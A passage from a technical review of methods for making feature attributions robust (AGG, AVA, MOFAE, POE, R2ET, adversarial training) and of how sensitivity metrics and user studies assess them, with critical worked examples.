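3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the changes has the smallest mean squared length.
4. Return the weighted sum of the attributions at $x$.

The third step is a convex problem with $k$ unknowns, however many features the input has. Infidelity is quadratic too, so AGG can minimise it instead, or a weighted sum of the two losses.

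The experimenters tested AGG on 500 ImageNet images and five networks, and scored the result on 200 fresh perturbations. The table gives average sensitivity for the best of up to seven gradient-based methods, their unweighted average, and AGG optimised for robustness. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards through the network. VarGrad scores a feature by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the input.

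| Network | Best single method | Unweighted average | AGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

AGG beats the best single method by 15% to 32%, while the unweighted average does worse than the best single method on four of the five networks. AGG also had the lowest max-sensitivity on every network and the lowest relative stability scores on ResNet18, although it optimises neither. The formula for $w^*$ is a better argument against the claim about weights of 0 and 1 than these results are, because AGG could still beat every single method on average with only those weights, by picking a different method for each image.

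In a separate faithfulness test on ResNet18, which used a different set of methods, AGG optimised only for robustness had an infidelity of 2.96, slightly worse than SmoothGrad's 2.92. Optimising AGG for both properties lowered its infidelity to 2.73. In the robustness test on the same network, this joint version had an average sensitivity of 0.427, slightly above the 0.410 in the table for the robustness-only version. There was therefore little reason to optimise AGG for robustness alone.

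Decker and colleagues also prove that the aggregate scores at least as well as the weighted average of the scores of the methods it combines, with a gain that depends on how much their attributions differ. Their formula is wrong for average sensitivity. Two constant attributions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, have zero sensitivity, and so does their average, but the formula gives the average a score of $-0.5$. The formula assumes that all methods share the same target, but each method is compared with its own attribution at the neighbour. It becomes correct if the gain depends on how much the methods' changes between the input and its neighbour differ, instead of how much their attributions differ.

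A more practical problem is that AGG chooses new weights for every input. Its objective keeps the weights fixed as the input moves, but a real neighbour would get its own weights. With the same two constant attributions, every choice of weights has zero loss, so AGG could return $(1,0)$ at one input and $(0,1)$ at a near-duplicate. In the experiments, the weights often ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1 between images, though this does not show that they jump between neighbours. Assuming that the 200 fresh perturbations were scored with the original weights, the published sensitivity scores would not include the effect of any such jumps. POE's transductive version avoids this by comparing the final attributions with each other.

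AGG can also combine versions of one method that use different settings, which avoids having to choose between them. In one experiment it combined six versions of LIME with different image patches and different limits on the number of patches highlighted, and it gave more weight to the sparse versions when the object in the photograph was small. AGG requires more computation, since running seven methods at 51 inputs each produces 357 attributions per explained image, some of which need many gradients. Decker and colleagues consider this acceptable for critical decisions, but they warn that the aggregate would inherit any weakness that all the methods share.

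### Averaging over similar cases

Bhatt and colleagues had another proposal, called Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), which averages one method's attributions over real records. To explain a patient, AVA finds the $k$ most similar patients in the training data, computes Shapley values for each of them, and weights them by the inverse of their distance from the patient:

$$E_{\text{AVA}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{z}E_{\text{SHAP}}(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_{z}1/\rho(x,z)},$$

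where the sums run over the $k$ neighbours and $\rho$ is the distance between inputs. The proposal resembles the way a doctor draws on past cases.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA's attributions are Shapley values, but these values explain a weighted average of the neighbours' outputs. The formula doesn't use the model's output at $x$. If a patient has an unusual risk score, AVA will explain the more ordinary risk scores of similar patients instead. The neighbours don't need to share the patient's predicted label, so near a decision boundary their attributions may partly cancel.

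The experimenters compared AVA with SHAP on the three tabular datasets they had used before.

| Dataset | Average sensitivity, SHAP → AVA | Max-sensitivity, SHAP → AVA |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.52 |
| Iris | 0.22 → 0.13 | 1.20 → 1.18 |
| MIMIC | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.72 |

Average sensitivity fell by 56% on Adult, 41% on Iris and 34% on MIMIC. Max-sensitivity improved less, and on Iris the improvement was negligible compared with the reported spread of about 0.3. The comparison did not include faithfulness, the property most at risk when an explanation does not use the model's output for the input being explained.

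AVA can be more sensitive than SHAP, although Bhatt and colleagues say that it must be less sensitive because it is a convex combination. Their result covers fixed weights, but AVA's weights and neighbours change with $x$. An example is the model $f(x)=x$, for which SHAP with a reference of zero also gives $x$, with training records at 0, 1 and 3. With $k=2$, an input just below 1.5 has the neighbours 1 and 0, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its AVA score is 0.75. Just above 1.5, the neighbour at 3 replaces the one at 0 and the score becomes 1.5. This jump makes AVA's local stability unbounded, while SHAP changes smoothly.

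### Searching the whole Pareto front

AGG and POE both require the desired balance between properties to be set in advance. In *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed MOFAE, which instead offers the user a choice of balances. Tadesse and colleagues describe MOFAE as using a genetic algorithm to produce a collection of explanations. Such algorithms generally score a population of candidates on every property, favour those that no other candidate beats on all of them, and combine and alter the survivors to make new candidates. Over many rounds, the population should spread along the Pareto front.

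A conference summary of the work, *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning* (2024), reports that the method scores better than existing ones on faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity, and that it produces more diverse explanations to suit different stakeholders. For example, a bank could show one of these explanations to its auditor and another to the applicant.

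Tadesse and colleagues object that the search is random, so a user cannot ask for a particular balance or adjust one slightly. This criticism is fair when the losses are convex, because POE can then reach the front at any ratio of weights. But when the losses are not convex, as with max-sensitivity after scaling to unit length, a weighted sum can miss parts of the front. For example, suppose three explanations have the loss pairs $(0,1)$, $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(1,0)$. None is better than another on both properties, so all three are on the front. If the weights add up to 1, the middle explanation always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while at least one of the others has 0.5 or less. No weights will therefore select the middle explanation, although many users might prefer it, whereas a search like MOFAE's can find it.

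### POE's comparison with its rivals

The main experiment by Tadesse and colleagues used simple functions with known gradients: sums of cubes, sines or exponentials of the features, a cubic function with products between features, and several sines with added trends or distorted inputs. They describe the inputs as a grid of 100 points per dimension between $-5$ and 5, which makes a million points for three features. Every pair of inputs had the same similarity weight. They ran SmoothGrad and LIME at various noise widths and gave AGG six explanations, three from each method. MOFAE started from the same six plus another 100 SmoothGrad explanations.

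In their plots, POE covers the entire front between faithfulness and robustness. The rivals fell short in different ways:

- SmoothGrad and LIME often moved away from the front as the noise widened, and on the exponential function they could become worse on both properties.
- AGG missed the front on the cubic function because its ingredients were too far from it.
- MOFAE returned suboptimal explanations for the cubic function with products, and found few of the very robust explanations for the plain cubic and exponential functions.
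- SHAP has no setting to adjust, so it gave only one explanation per function, which was not optimal.

No other method could have beaten POE in this comparison, because POE finds the exact minimum of a convex loss and was scored on the losses it minimises. The experiment can only show how far the other methods fall short, and for three of the functions SmoothGrad's shortfall can be calculated. The next table does this for one feature, with inputs spread evenly from $-5$ to 5 and SmoothGrad's expected attribution for $\delta=1$. The robustness loss is the mean squared difference between the attributions of two random inputs. The last column gives POE's loss when $\lambda_R$ is chosen so that its gradient-matching loss equals SmoothGrad's.

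| Function | SmoothGrad's gradient-matching loss | Robustness loss, plain gradient | Robustness loss, SmoothGrad | Robustness loss, POE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| $\sin x$ | 0.073 | 0.872 | 0.321 | 0.304 |
| $e^x$ | 463 | 1,762 | 4,790 | 133 |

SmoothGrad is very poor for the exponential function but almost optimal for the sine. When the mean gradient is zero, as it is for a sine over whole periods, SmoothGrad and POE both multiply every gradient by the same factor, so they give identical attributions. Adding the same function of more features does not change these comparisons.

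The calculation also shows that POE's task here is simple, because with equal similarity weights its solution is a mixture of the gradient and the mean gradient in the same proportion at every input. AGG could have produced the same mixtures if the experimenters had added the mean gradient, as a constant attribution, to the attributions it combines. Decker and colleagues recommend a diverse set of methods, but six explanations from SmoothGrad and LIME are not very diverse. On the cubic function, all the SmoothGrad explanations and all mixtures of them have the same robustness loss, apart from sampling error. A comparison of explanations of a cubic function suggests that AGG also had few distinct solutions available, since its explanations for two different balances had the same top feature at every input.

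The comparison may also have been unfair to LIME, because the formula that Tadesse and colleagues print fits a linear model without an intercept. For $x^3$ at $x=2$, where the gradient is 12, narrow noise should then give a score close to $8/2=4$, because the fitted line has to pass through the origin. With an intercept, the score would approach 12. At a noise width of 0.00001, LIME and SmoothGrad should both return the gradient, yet they agreed on the top feature for only 75% of inputs. The missing intercept is a likely reason. How well this version of LIME matches the gradient is therefore weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it.

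How much control POE offers also depends on how the losses are scaled. If they are plain sums, as printed, the attributions shrink further towards the mean gradient as the number of inputs grows. For a million inputs and $\lambda_R=0.1$, with the two weights adding up to 1, deviations from the mean gradient are multiplied by about 0.0000045, so the attributions are practically constant. Halving the deviations takes a $\lambda_R$ of about 0.0000005. Dividing each loss by its number of terms gives a far more useful scale, with factors of 0.82, 0.33 and 0.05 when $\lambda_R$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The experiments probably used either this division or far fewer inputs. Raising $\lambda_R$ always shifts the balance towards robustness, but the user can predict how far only if the losses are scaled sensibly.

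### Larger models and running times

Tadesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 random inputs with ten features, on one-hidden-layer networks trained on a solar-flare dataset, and on a ResNet with ten ImageNet photographs. POE was again on the front. On the photographs, the other methods' explanations were concentrated in one corner of the plot. If the photographs also had equal similarity weights, a better robustness score on them only means that unrelated pictures got more similar maps, which few users would want.

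The largest test used ResNet-50, with 1,000 photographs to explain and up to 1,000 others as inducing points. As the number of inducing points grew, the total loss of the Gaussian process solution quickly approached that of the transductive solution. This supports using Gaussian process regression for new inputs. The test compared these two POE settings only with each other, so it does not show that either is more useful than SmoothGrad.

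For inputs with few features, the reported running times per setting are as follows.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| POE | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 |
| AGG | 33.01 |
| MOFAE | 40.51 |

POE is fast when all similarity weights are equal because it only needs the gradients and their mean. Weights that depend on distance require solving a system with one equation per input. For the million-point grid, the full matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries and take 8 terabytes in double precision. The maximum form would need about $10^{12}$ constraints. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that POE slows down when it has to solve a quadratic program, and name scalability as a limitation. The published times are therefore least informative for local robustness, the version users are most likely to want.

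A fairer test would score every method on measures that none of them optimised, such as max-sensitivity in a ball around each input or infidelity under realistic perturbations. AGG has passed a partial test of this kind on ImageNet. The evidence for POE is mainly mathematical. It is the best method for a stated convex loss, but it is still unclear whether that loss reflects what the user needs.

### Changing the model instead

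POE, AGG, AVA and MOFAE leave the model unchanged. If the gradient jumps between two inputs, they can smooth the attribution only by departing from the gradient. Training a different model can remove the jump, so that the same attribution method can be both robust and faithful.

The self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 build the explanation into the model. The output is

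$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where the $h_i(x)$ are concepts, either the raw features or higher-level ones that the network learns, and the scores $\theta_i(x)$ are the explanation. The scores take part in computing the output, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. To keep them stable, training adds a penalty to the usual prediction loss. By the product rule,

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\nabla h_i(x)+\sum_ih_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x).$$

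The penalty is the length of the last sum, which is zero if the scores do not change with the input. A larger penalty weight pushes the network to behave locally like a linear model of its concepts.

If the concepts are the raw features, the penalty is the distance between the explanation $\theta(x)$ and the gradient, so it is a form of gradient matching. As in ordinary gradient matching, a low value does not guarantee stability. Take

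$$\theta_1(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x_1-x_2)}},\qquad\theta_2(x)=1-\theta_1(x).$$

For large $k$, this network nearly returns the larger of its two features, and its explanation switches from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ where the features are equal. The penalty stays below 0.32 everywhere and is close to zero away from the switch. But the scores change at a rate of $k/2$ at the switch, which grows without bound as $k$ increases, so the trained network's local stability still needs to be measured.

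Adversarial training keeps the ordinary network structure. At each step, the training procedure searches for a small change to each input that raises the prediction loss as much as possible, and then updates the model to do better on the changed inputs. It was developed to make predictions robust, but Yeh and colleagues argue that it also makes gradients smooth. For a classifier with two classes and logistic loss $\ell$, they prove that

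$$\mathbb E\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\le\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x)\|_*+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\nabla^2f(x+\delta)\|.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the one that limits $\delta$. The left side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, and the right side adds penalties for steep gradients and high curvature. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the training in effect minimises these penalties, but lowering a quantity does not necessarily lower its upper bound. The earlier function $a\sin(x/a)$ with $a=0.001$ is a counterexample. Its output never changes by more than 0.002, so an adversary can raise the logistic loss by at most 0.002, and removing the oscillations would barely lower the loss that adversarial training minimises. Yet the function's curvature reaches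 1,000, which makes the last term 5 when $\epsilon=0.1$.

The experiment is more encouraging than the theorem. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an existing adversarially trained one. Each cell gives the ordinary network's score, then the adversarially trained network's.

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
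| Integrated gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Attribution that minimises infidelity | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

Both scores improved for every attribution, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The max-sensitivity of 2.32 for gradient times input on an ordinary MNIST network is impossible for vectors of unit length, and the same paper's main table gives 0.56. Starting from 0.56, the fall to 0.21 would be 63% instead of 91%. For SHAP, the two tables give the same values for the ordinary network, and the fall is 34%.

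The infidelity scores have a similar problem, because infidelity grows with the square of the model's output. If the adversarially trained network's outputs were 2.6 times smaller, that alone would lower the gradient's infidelity by as much as the table shows. A comparison between models should divide infidelity by the mean squared change in output and cover more than one network of each kind.

Penalising the gradient, the curvature or the size of the weights is an alternative to adversarial training. Yeh and colleagues note that the first two penalties are slow because they require second or third derivatives during training. R2ET, a more recent training method, is designed to keep the ranking of the top features stable.

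Another option, which needs no retraining, is to deploy the model's average output over noisy copies of the input, $\mathbb E[f(x+\xi)]$, in place of $f(x)$. SmoothGrad's expected attribution is the exact gradient of this averaged model, so scores that were only approximate for the original model are perfectly faithful to the deployed one, as measured by gradient matching. However, each prediction needs many evaluations of the network, and some predictions will change.

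Whether a model can be changed to make its attributions more robust depends on who needs the explanation and when. A bank that is still developing a credit model can train it for stable attributions and check how that affects accuracy. An auditor examining a vendor's system usually cannot alter it, and may not even have access to its gradients. A hospital may need fresh approval before it replaces a certified diagnostic model. If a rejected applicant asks why the bank turned her down last month, the explanation has to describe the model that made the decision, even if retraining it might give later applicants more stable explanations.

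## What a low sensitivity score shows, and what it does not

The comparisons between smoothing, direct optimisation and retraining rely heavily on sensitivity scores, so they are only as trustworthy as the scores. A constant attribution gets a perfect score even though it contains no information about the model. A low score can also mislead if the metric fails to detect instability, or if it measures a kind of change that users don't notice.

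### Tests with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity on two cases where they expected a particular score. In one, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, circles and crosses on textured backgrounds to predict a number that depended on the shapes in each image. A decision tree reaches its output by comparing one pixel at a time with a threshold, so anyone can see which pixels it used. The explanation scored each of these pixels by how much its comparisons helped sort the training images. Because such explanations are correct by construction, the researchers expected a sensitivity of 0, and both metrics gave 0.000.

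For the other case, they replaced the explanation with Gaussian noise and the model's output with uniform noise. They expected a score of 1, meaning no robustness, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They concluded that both metrics are unreliable because neither identifies random explanations as unstable.

That conclusion does not follow, because neither metric has an upper limit of 1. Both are distances, and the distance between two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise averages 1.13 for a single feature and about 45 for 1,000 features. A score of 0.011 is possible only if the software divided the distances by something large or gave neighbouring images nearly the same noise. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low score to the small neighbourhood, but if every neighbour gets fresh noise, the distance is just as large for close neighbours as for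 remote ones. On the scale they used, 0.011 may indicate complete instability. The metrics did distinguish the correct explanations from the random ones, since the correct ones scored zero and the confidence intervals for the random ones excluded zero.

The decision-tree test is questionable too, because a correct explanation need not be robust. A tree might first check whether an applicant's income is above 40,000, then use debt for the higher earners and age for the others. Two applicants with incomes just above and just below 40,000 would have different correct explanations, so a working metric should give a positive score near that threshold. The zeros therefore suggest that the sampled neighbours followed the same path through the tree, or that any differences were too small to show in three decimals.

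Evaluators can get a reference value by scoring random attributions on the same scale as the real ones. Two random attributions with many features are almost perpendicular, so after scaling to unit length, the distance between them is close to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. A method that scores 1.3 on this scale is barely more stable than noise. A good way to check the software is to run it on a function whose max-sensitivity is known. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and a disc of radius $r$, the gradient's max-sensitivity is exactly $r$, and 50 random samples should give about $0.99r$.

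Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten evaluation metrics. Nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network's output, so they didn't assume a correct score for any metric and checked only whether each one behaves consistently. They made small changes to the input or the network's weights that kept the predicted label the same, and large changes that altered it. A metric's scores should stay similar and rank the attribution methods in the same order after a small change, but should change and get worse after a large one. Each metric's overall result is the average of four sub-scores between 0 and 1.

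On ImageNet, max-sensitivity scored 0.610 and local stability 0.615. Hedström and colleagues list local stability as better, but the difference is negligible next to standard deviations of about 0.07. Both metrics ranked three attribution methods consistently, with 90% to 94% of ranks staying the same after a small change.

The overall scores look worse than they should, partly because the similarity sub-score is the average p-value of a test that compares a metric's scores before and after a small change. If the change has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Max-sensitivity and local stability got between 0.45 and 0.57, about what a metric unaffected by the change would get. The best realistic overall score is therefore closer to 0.875 than to 1.

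The other reason is the expectation that a large change should make robustness worse. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity got worse in only 2.3% of cases, although the scores clearly changed. A badly disrupted model can have very stable attributions, so this need not be a fault in the metric. For example, a linear model with random weights makes useless predictions, but its gradient is the same everywhere.

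### Distance between vectors or order of features

Max-sensitivity, local stability and average sensitivity normally use the Euclidean distance between attributions, but many users see only a list of the most important features. The table compares one applicant's attribution with those of two neighbours.

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Age | Distance from applicant | Top two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
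| Applicant | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | | Income, debt |
| Neighbour A | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.045 | Age, savings |
| Neighbour B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.990 | Income, debt |

Neighbour B's attribution is 22 times as far from the applicant's as neighbour A's is, but a lender who reports the top two features would give B the same reasons as the applicant and A completely different ones. The small Euclidean distance for A correctly reflects how little has changed, since all four features matter about equally. The top-two list is misleading because it leaves out this near-tie.

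In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, proposed R2ET, the training method mentioned earlier, to keep the top $k$ features the same under small changes to the input. It works on the gaps between scores. Let $h_{ij}(x)=E_i(x)-E_j(x)$ be the gap between a top feature $i$ and a feature $j$ outside the top $k$. For gradient attributions, the gap changes by at most $\|H_i-H_j\|_2$ per unit of distance, where $H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian. The two features therefore cannot swap places as long as the input moves by less than

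$$\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|_2},$$

with the maximum taken over the neighbourhood. R2ET tries to increase this distance by rewarding wide gaps and penalising curvature. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and the features are numbered from the highest score to the lowest. The two extra terms add two backward passes through the network to each training step. Adversarial training can need 40 search steps for each training example.

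Chen and colleagues attacked the trained networks with small input changes designed to push features out of the top $k$. They measured the percentage of top features that stayed there, with $k=8$ for the tabular datasets and $k=50$ for the rest. They compared R2ET with other methods, including adversarial training, a curvature penalty and replacing ReLU with softplus. They also tested three variants of R2ET, which dropped the curvature penalty, compared only the pairs with the smallest gaps, or did both.

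| Dataset | Ordinary network | Best rival | R2ET | Best of R2ET and its variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Retinal scans | 71.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| BP (brain networks) | 69.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

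The full method beats the best rival on three of the eight datasets, and by more than a point only on ADHD. On Bank it does worse than the ordinary network. The last column reports the best of four versions, chosen after the results were known, which makes it look better. The percentages are also not comparable across rows. Randomly choosing eight of the 16 COMPAS features would keep half of the top eight on average, whereas randomly choosing 50 MNIST pixels would keep about 6% of the top 50.

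The experiments support the claim that distance and ranking can diverge. On ADHD, an attack that maximised the Euclidean distance left 81% of the ordinary network's top features in place, compared with 46% for the attack on the ranking. The exception was the retinal scans, where the features were 512 internal neurons instead of pixels. The distance attack displaced more of the top neurons than the ranking attack did for every network except the ordinary one. Under the distance attack, the ordinary network kept 78% of its top neurons, while R2ET and its variants kept between 60% and 71%. So training for stable rankings did not protect against every attack, although Chen and colleagues say their guarantee does.

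They also proposed a metric called thickness, which averages the gap between two features over the straight lines from $x$ to random neighbours $x'$:

$$\Theta_{ij}(x)=\mathbb E_{x'}\int_0^1h_{ij}\big((1-t)x+tx'\big)\,dt .$$

The thickness of the top $k$ is the mean pairwise thickness over all pairs of a top feature and another feature. On COMPAS, the number of attack steps needed to make an input's first two features swap places had a correlation of 0.89 with thickness and 0.06 with the norm of the Hessian. A low Hessian norm throughout the neighbourhood guarantees low max-sensitivity for the gradient, so this result suggests that low sensitivity may be weak evidence that the top features will stay the same. The result comes from one model and one dataset with only 16 features.

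Rankings have the opposite problem on images. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the overlap of the top $k$ pixels penalises a one-pixel shift as much as a move to the other side of the picture. The paper instead counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. In one photograph of a flower, an attack left only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, but 62% of the original top pixels were within two pixels of a top pixel in the new map.

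On ImageNet, random noise reduced the top-1,000 overlap for a ResNet-50's gradient to 38%. With a tolerance of three pixels, the figure was 79%. For integrated gradients, the tolerance raised it from 26% to 71%. These increases are partly automatic, because a tolerance of three pixels gives every top pixel a window of 49. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the chance that a random pixel falls within three pixels of at least one of 1,000 randomly scattered pixels is about

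$$1-\Big(1-\frac{49}{50{,}176}\Big)^{1000}\approx0.62,$$

compared with 2% for an exact match. Real maps are more clustered than this, which usually lowers the level expected by chance, but a score of 79% still means little without that level beside it. Kamath and colleagues also suggest selecting top pixels that are some distance apart, which spreads the windows over more of the image and raises the chance level further.

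They also tested their tolerant measure on people. Participants saw a flower photograph with two attribution maps, one for the original image and one for a noisy or attacked copy, without knowing which was which. They reported that 70% of answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with exact overlap. But an answer counted for exact overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. The other three answers counted for the tolerant measure: the maps were the same, they were different but both related to the image, or the altered map was better. Someone choosing among the four answers at random would agree with the tolerant measure 75% of the time.

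The same paper gives reason to doubt that adversarial training makes attributions robust on large datasets. Adversarial training helped on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it lowered the gradient's top-1,000 overlap under random noise from 38% to 17%, or from 79% to 72% with the three-pixel tolerance. DeepLIFT's overlap rose from 29% to 56%, so the effect depends on the attribution method.

Exact overlap is a reasonable measure for loan applications, because features such as income and debt have no spatial position and swapping one for the other changes the reasons given to the applicant. For images, it makes sense to tolerate small shifts if the evaluator also reports the overlap expected by chance.

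### Software settings that change the score

Even with a fixed definition, the score can depend on software settings. In Quantus, attribution normalisation is off by default in the signature of the max-sensitivity function, but the option's description lists the default as on. If a user reports only that they used the default, readers will be unsure whether the attributions were normalised, and so which scale the score is on.

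If normalisation is on, Quantus by default divides each attribution by its maximum, which can exaggerate a change in one pixel. Suppose one pixel scores 10 and 1,000 others score 1, and at a neighbouring input the top score falls to 5 while the others stay the same. The raw change is 5, or 15% of the attribution's length. After division by the maximum, the other 1,000 scores rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the change is 95% of the length. Another option takes absolute values first, which makes $(5,-5)$ and $(-5,5)$ identical even though they point in opposite directions.

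Quantus also has a setting for the norm in a denominator, although the definition of max-sensitivity has no denominator. If the software divides by the length of the input, the same change in attribution gets a score 255 times lower when pixel values run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1. This could explain the strange result for random explanations. The distance between two noise maps with $D$ pixels is about $\sqrt{2D}$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and their root mean square is about 130, the length of the image is about $130\sqrt D$. The ratio is then $\sqrt2/130\approx0.011$ for an image of any size, which matches the max-sensitivity score that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reported.

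The number of samples matters mostly for the maximum, which random sampling underestimates. It also matters when an evaluator turns on the option to return no score if the prediction changes, because a single noisy copy with a different label then removes the input. If 1% of neighbours have a different label, an input keeps its score 82% of the time with 20 samples but 13% with the default of 200.

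A tutorial for Quantus computes the average sensitivity of integrated gradients for 32 photographs, with 20 noisy copies of each, and prints 20 of the scores. Turning the option on removes eight of these 20 scores. Seven of the eight were below the mean, so the mean rises from 0.0064 to 0.0074 and the attributions appear 17% more sensitive. The same-output condition excludes only the neighbours with a different label, so it would have kept these photographs in the mean.

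The tutorial's code also contains a mistake. It explains each original photograph for the class that the network predicts, but passes the correct labels to the metric, which apparently uses them to explain the noisy copies. If the network misclassifies a photograph, the score includes the difference between explanations of two classes and would be positive even without noise. Misclassification is probably common here, because the code gives the network pixel values from 0 to 255, and the network is designed for values from $-1$ to 1. The scores therefore illustrate what the option does, but reveal little about integrated gradients.

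The noise is often unlike any real variation in the data, for categorical features as well as for images. The model may behave erratically on such inputs, which raises the score, or it may be unaffected by the noise but still very sensitive to changes that do occur in real data. A low score is therefore evidence of robustness only to the perturbations used to compute it.

A low average sensitivity can hide high sensitivity for one group of people. Subhash and colleagues list homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups, as a separate property. If sensitivity is 0.1 for 90% of applicants and 1.0 for a minority of 10%, the average is 0.19, which looks low even though the minority's explanations are ten times as sensitive as everyone else's. A lender should therefore report the scores for each group separately.

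### Do robust attributions help people?

Most user studies compare methods such as LIME and SHAP, which differ in many ways at once, so the results cannot show whether robustness made the difference. Nofshin and colleagues instead computed attributions that differed in chosen properties. They began with simulated users, which were small decision trees that learned from examples how to answer questions about a model. To imitate human limits, the trees could ask only two questions in a row and saw numbers rounded to one significant figure. The simulated users had three tasks:

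- predict the model's output;
- decide whether the output would fall if one feature changed by a given amount;
- decide whether the model had used a forbidden feature.

The models were mathematical functions in which the properties conflict, such as a linear trend with rapid oscillations on top. For each function, the researchers found the most faithful attributions they could, either with no other requirement or while also requiring them to be robust, sparse (few non-zero scores) or both. From the simulations, the researchers correctly predicted which property would help real people with each task, including that robustness would help with questions about changed features. The simulated users most accurately predicted the decisions of the people who performed best.

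The researchers kept the conditions in which the simulated users had performed differently with different explanations, and chose test questions on which the predicted winner was most likely to win. This is a sensible way to check a hypothesis with few participants, but it probably exaggerates how much robustness would help with ordinary questions about ordinary models.

The study also used an extreme form of robustness. Its robust attributions had to have a local stability score of exactly zero, so they did not change at all within the neighbourhood. In the printed example, two inputs get the same robust attribution. The result shows that a well-chosen constant can be more useful than a local slope for some questions, but not that reducing a method's max-sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.3 would help anyone.

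The benefit may even come from faithfulness at a larger scale. For example, $f(x)=x+0.3\sin(10x)$ is a trend with oscillations like those in the study. Its gradient at $x=0.314$ is $-2$, while a constant attribution of 1 matches the slope of the trend.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.15 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
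| +1 | +1.16 | −2 | +1 |

The constant attribution gives the right direction for a large change in the input but the wrong one for a small change, and the gradient does the reverse. Measuring infidelity with perturbations of the same size as the change would identify the better attribution in both cases, without considering robustness.

The study in which people guessed whether a network relied on a picture or its caption does not show whether robustness helps people either. Yeh and colleagues chose its attributions to compare infidelity, and did not vary sensitivity separately. SmoothGrad is usually less sensitive than the plain gradient, but participants did no better than chance with either. To isolate the effect of robustness, an experimenter would have to give people attributions that differ in sensitivity but have the same infidelity for the changes they are asked about, and see whether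 lower sensitivity improves their answers.
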